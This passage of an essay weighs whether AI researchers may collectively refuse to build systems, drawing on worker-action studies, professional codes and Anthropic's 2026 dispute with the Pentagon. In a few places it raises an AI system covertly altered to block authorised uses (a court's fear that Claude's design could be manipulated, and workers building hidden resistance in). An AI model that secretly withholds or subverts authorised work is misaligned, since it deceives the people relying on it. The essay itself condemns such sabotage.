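Democracies settle disagreements about war, policing and technology through elections, legislatures and courts, and the losing side accepts the result until it can change it. A successful refusal lets a few dozen workers, whom voters did not elect and cannot remove, bypass this process. At an AI laboratory, these workers are also much richer than most of the people they claim to protect. Their power comes from their scarce skills, whether or not they are right. If they are wrong, the patients or soldiers who needed the system they blocked have nobody to appeal to.

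People who sympathise with the researchers may object when other workers use the same power. Suppose voters elect a government that promises to catch wealthy tax evaders, and 30 engineers at the only firm able to write the software refuse because they think taxation is theft. They may be just as sincere as researchers who fear AI. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to force out most of a board whose job was to oversee the company for humanity's benefit.

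This is awkward for anyone who thinks researchers have a duty to organise. On Collins's account, they have that duty only if the group could prevent the harm. But the better able the group is to prevent it, the closer its refusal comes to a veto. A pledge at one company leaves its rivals free to build the system, while a pledge at every frontier laboratory might leave nobody able to build it.

The objection has less force against commercial decisions. Managers are also a small, well-paid and unelected group. The public hasn't forbidden a lawful product, but it usually hasn't asked for it either, and the company could drop it at any time because it wasn't profitable. Managers have a better claim than the staff to direct the company's work, since the owners appointed them and the staff agreed to follow instructions in return for pay. But a researcher who breaks that agreement wrongs her employer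 rather than the electorate.

Refusing to carry out an elected government's policy is harder to defend, but a government's right to choose a policy doesn't give it a right to any particular person's help. If voters want more prisons, that doesn't oblige any architect to design one. The government can hire another architect, employ its own or ask the legislature for the power to compel the work, so a refusal blocks the policy only if all of these fail.

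Elections also do not protect everyone. The people a weapon is meant to hit usually live abroad and have no vote, and a majority can vote to mistreat a minority. The engineers who signed the Never Again pledge would have had good reason to refuse to build a registry of Muslims even if most voters had wanted one. But researchers who merely think a policy is unwise have no such reason to override it.

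### Three claims that workers make

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) studied 25 collective actions involving AI between 2010 and 2020 to learn what grounds workers themselves give. They took these from more than 300 actions in their Collective Action in Tech archive, which Boag and colleagues also used. Each action had to involve at least two workers and a cause that mattered to a wider public. Seven American companies account for 58% of the archive.

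The study covers "designers", who build or apply AI, and "trainers", who supply its data, fill in for it or take orders from it. Their claims fall into three kinds. The counts below add up to more than 25 because some actions relied on more than one kind of claim.

| Claim | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| We are subject to the system | 11 | Uber drivers sued over an algorithm that dismissed them |
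| We made it | 15 | Microsoft staff opposed a bid for a military cloud contract |
| We know it from close up | 8 | Researchers opposed a paper on predicting criminality from images |

The first claim is very persuasive when food couriers in China make it. Couriers showed that delivery apps had sent them along dangerous routes, including against the traffic on one-way streets. People who bear a risk like this should have a say in it, but so should the pedestrians they might hit. Few AI researchers are in the couriers' position. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also include workers who identify with an affected community, such as the 250 Microsoft employees who asked the company to drop Seattle's police as a customer. These employees had seen or suffered police violence at protests. They had a good claim to be heard, but no better than that of protesters who didn't work at Microsoft. If AI could kill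 everyone, researchers have the same stake as other people, which entitles neither them nor their managers to decide for everyone.

Having made something gives a worker only a limited claim to control how it is used. A carpenter who has sold a table can't forbid the buyer to sign a death warrant on it, though she can refuse to make him another. Similarly, an engineer can withhold future work, but she has no right to delete work she has already been paid for.

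Workers often know things the public can't learn elsewhere. In one of the study's cases, data workers had to label photographs of homes in which people were naked or changing, and they warned that these people might not know anyone was watching. The AT&T employees and other computer scientists warned in 1986 that the software for Reagan's missile shield would be unreliable. They were well placed to judge whether the shield would work, but no better placed than other citizens to decide whether America should want one. Expertise gives workers a strong claim to be heard, and sometimes a duty to warn, but only one of the 25 actions relied on expertise alone.

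None of these claims entitles workers to make the final decision. But a coordinated refusal might consist only of 30 people each withholding future work. If each may do this alone, it seems that all 30 may do it together.

What one person may do alone isn't always acceptable when a group agrees to do it together. A grocer can raise her prices, but if every grocer in town secretly agrees to raise them, customers have nowhere else to go, and most countries forbid such agreements. The grocers use their joint power to enrich themselves at other people's expense. Researchers who openly refuse to build a system, to protect strangers and at some loss to themselves, are doing something different. If they offer to finish it for a large enough bonus, their refusal starts to resemble the grocers' agreement.

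### What a profession owes the public

Engineers could also appeal to their professional codes. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, members must hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount". If an employer overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers life or property, she must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a computing professional must report signs of dangerous risks and may need to blow the whistle if leaders don't act, though the code includes a warning that misguided reports can do harm.

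These codes strengthen the case for refusing to approve a system that is likely to fail. They are less useful for deciding whether to refuse work on a surveillance system that works as the government intends, because people disagree about what the public's welfare requires. The codes also call mainly for reporting and withdrawing, not for joint pressure. Earlier versions of the engineers' code barred members from strikes or "other collective coercive action". Most software engineers need no licence, so they can ignore a code without losing the right to work.

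The American Medical Association forbids its members to take part in executions, even lawful ones. North Carolina's medical board adopted a similar rule and threatened to discipline doctors who broke it, although state law required a doctor to be present. In 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board couldn't punish doctors for doing what the legislature had required. That seems a reasonable division of authority. A doctor could still refuse to attend, but the profession couldn't use its control over licences to stop a willing colleague from attending.

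### Asking for a voice

In a three-part series for the blog OnLabor, Jacki Silbermann, then a Harvard law student, asks for less than a veto. She considers six arguments for legally protecting workers who strike or bargain over the morality of their employer's business, which American law now does only in part. Such protection would let workers make their employer listen and put pressure on it, but the employer could still refuse their demands.

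Silbermann's first argument is that the law should set rules for bargaining and leave the two sides to choose the subjects, though she admits this would help sought-after engineers much more than low-paid workers in weak unions. Her second is that people should take part in decisions that affect their lives at work, as they do in decisions that affect them as citizens. She thinks this includes moral decisions, because workers feel like accomplices when their company does wrong. Her third is that workers have a partial property right in the firm because they have a stake in it, though she concedes that American courts are very unlikely to accept this. Even if they did, investors and pension savers also have stakes.

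In the last post, Silbermann turns to moral agency. She quotes a Google engineer who found it "gut-wrenching" that the immigration enforcement agency was using the software she was proudest of. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, would say that such an engineer is free to leave. Silbermann replies that changing jobs is hard and that the next technology company may well have similar contracts. That is a good reason to let people object without resigning. But Silbermann recognises that moral agency is an awkward basis for union power, since a union acts on the majority's view and some members will disagree with it on grounds of conscience.

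Her argument from free expression is the most useful reply to the charge that workers bypass democracy. She follows the law professor Cynthia Estlund, who argued that private employees can tell the public important things about powerful companies. Google's work on Project Maven stayed secret for six months, until employees searched internal files and code and found signs of what it was for. Voters can't judge a contract they have never heard of, so in this case the employees made democratic control easier. But the argument only supports workers informing the public, not making decisions on its behalf.

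Finally, Silbermann suggests that more worker power would offset the political power of corporations. This argument applies better to warehouse staff than to AI researchers, some of whom own millions of dollars' worth of shares in those corporations.

Reis (2025) gives workers a larger role in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, a position paper with no new data. Reis argues that regulation alone won't prevent AI's harms, because states gain power from having strong technology companies and so have an incentive to rely on them instead of restraining them. Researchers and engineers influence what gets built and whose values it reflects, so Reis considers them geopolitical actors in their own right. Reis proposes working with them to design tools and practices that would help them examine which states their work serves and how they might resist from within.

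Reis gives a good reason not to leave everything to governments, especially when the government is the customer. A defence ministry that wants a weapon isn't a neutral judge of whether a company should supply it. But influence doesn't give anyone the right to use it, and the more powerful AI workers are, the more they need to justify what they do. Reis also deliberately leaves out data labellers and content moderators, so the people reflecting on everyone's behalf would be a relatively privileged group.

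### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows what can happen when a supplier refuses an elected government. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of its model, Claude, and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if it wanted a different supplier.

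Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, a claim based on close knowledge of the system. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. He also worried that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, but whether the law is adequate is a question for citizens generally, on which an AI company has no special authority.

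On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. An hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

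Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers interference by "any person". The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the broader measures.

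On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it.

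*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the America First Policy Institute's own brief, the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. The institute argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. It added that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

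This goes too far as a description of Anthropic's refusal, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else, as Hegseth had pointed out and Lin agreed. But the institute's point about altering technology is serious. A buyer can go elsewhere if a supplier openly declines a job, but may not discover a refusal hidden inside the product until it is in use. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work. Lin had found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military was running it, and that its two restrictions were only terms in a contract.

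Staff at rival companies supported Anthropic's court challenge to its risk designation. MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026) reports that 37 engineers, scientists and researchers from OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power". Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean was among them. They left the decision to the judges, so they were not exercising a veto.

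### If the engineers had refused

Suppose Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and 30 of its engineers had then declined to adapt Claude for autonomous weapons. They would have been defying their employer as well as the government. But Anthropic's executives are unelected, just as its engineers are. Anyone who thinks Amodei was entitled to refuse the Pentagon on grounds of conscience needs to explain why his engineers wouldn't have had the same right to refuse him.

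The workers' claim would be stronger than the company's in one respect, because a person's control over her own labour matters more than a firm's control over its sales. American law can require a company to fill government orders, but outside conscription it can't force an engineer to stay in her job.

They would also have less protection. Lin's ruling relied on the First Amendment, which stops the government from punishing its critics. As Silbermann notes, that protection doesn't extend to employees of private companies, so an employer could dismiss an engineer for criticism that the government couldn't lawfully punish, unless labour law protected her.

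An informal group is also harder to hold to account than a company. Anthropic published its position and had a chief executive whom the Pentagon could negotiate with. Thirty anonymous engineers might have no agreed demands and nobody who could accept an offer. Employees who organised a pledge across the industry would come much closer to a real veto than Anthropic did, because they could withdraw every suitable model and not just one company's.

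### Limits on a veto

The first limit is that workers may withhold their labour but not sabotage anything. An engineer who plants a flaw in a targeting system deceives people who may die relying on it, and her employer can't answer an objection it doesn't know about. Reis asks whether workers could build resistance into AI systems. If they did so secretly, they would be doing what the appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear. Workers who refuse should also hand over documents and passwords, and give notice before they stop maintaining a system that people depend on. Schindler was right to make defective munitions for the Nazis, but he lived under a murderous dictatorship that allowed no open opposition.

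Workers should also state their reasons. Anthropic named two uses it wouldn't support and explained why, so others could check its claims and disagree. Researchers who can't reveal a secret design can still describe the kind of harm they expect. Making a demand public makes it harder for workers to quietly trade it for a pay rise.

A third limit is that workers should leave room for a public decision. Britain's unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them. Similarly, researchers could refuse to finish a system until a regulator had examined it or a legislature had debated it. If the legislature then approved the system knowing the facts, the researchers should stop trying to prevent others from building it, though each could still decline to work on it. They would have reason to keep resisting collectively only if the system would violate basic rights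 or seriously harm people who had no say in the vote.

A government decision deserves more deference the more openly it was made. Hegseth set the "any lawful use" policy in a memorandum. He answers to an elected president, so the policy has some democratic authority, but less than a law that Congress openly debated and passed.

A delay also harms people if the system would have saved lives in the meantime. But the company can usually restart a paused project, whereas nobody can undo 1,000 injuries. This favours a short refusal, but not an indefinite one, when the danger is great and nobody independent has looked at it.

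Refusers should also govern themselves democratically, with a vote for everyone whose job the refusal puts at risk, including the contractors Reis leaves out. A vote stops a few well-known researchers from deciding alone to risk other people's livelihoods. It gives the team no authority over the public, however, because a team of 100 is only a small part of the public.

These limits reduce what the researchers have to justify, though they don't make the researchers representative of anyone. A team that openly stops work until the public has examined a system has to show only that the danger is serious and that nobody accountable to the public has properly considered it. It doesn't have to show that it should make the final decision.

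### The forty who disagree

So far, all 100 researchers in the running example have thought the project wrong. Suppose instead that 40 think it right, because they expect the system to prevent more injuries than it causes. Thirty refusals will still stop it, but they must now come from the other 60. If each of the 60 is independently 50% likely to refuse, the chance of reaching 30 is about 55%, compared with almost 100% when all 100 might refuse.

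The 60 should also consider that the 40 might be right. Suppose that each researcher judges independently and has a 60% chance of being right about whether the project does more harm than good. Starting from even odds, a 60–40 split means the 60 are more than 99.9% likely to be right. But colleagues read the same documents and influence one another. If their 100 opinions contain only as much information as five independent ones, split three to two, that probability falls to 60%.

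The system will injure 1,000 people if the objectors are right and prevent some number of injuries if the supporters are. With a 60% chance that the objectors are right, stopping it does more expected good only if that number is below 1,500. The objectors' view may deserve some extra weight, since everyone on the team is paid to finish the project and those who disliked it most may already have left. Even so, the objectors should find out what the 40 supporters expect the system to do before they stop it.

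Thirty objectors could stop the project even if the other 70 supported it. Each objector would still be free to withhold her own work. But the disagreement of 70 informed colleagues would be strong evidence that the objectors were mistaken, and they should hesitate to organise a refusal unless they could explain why so many others had missed the danger.

The refusers owe the project's 40 supporters a fair hearing. They could ask one supporter to write the case for going ahead and send it to everyone with the pledge. They shouldn't exaggerate the danger, publish the names of people who won't sign, or keep supporters off later projects. If the refusal succeeds, the 40 will lose work they believed in and perhaps a bonus, but that loss doesn't oblige anyone to help build something she thinks will injure people. If some of the 40 leave to build the system elsewhere, their former colleagues can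 argue against them in public but shouldn't damage their work.

The 40 owe something in return. They can argue against the pledge and keep working, but they shouldn't sign it intending to back out. If a manager asks who is organising it, they can refuse to answer, even though they hope the pledge fails.
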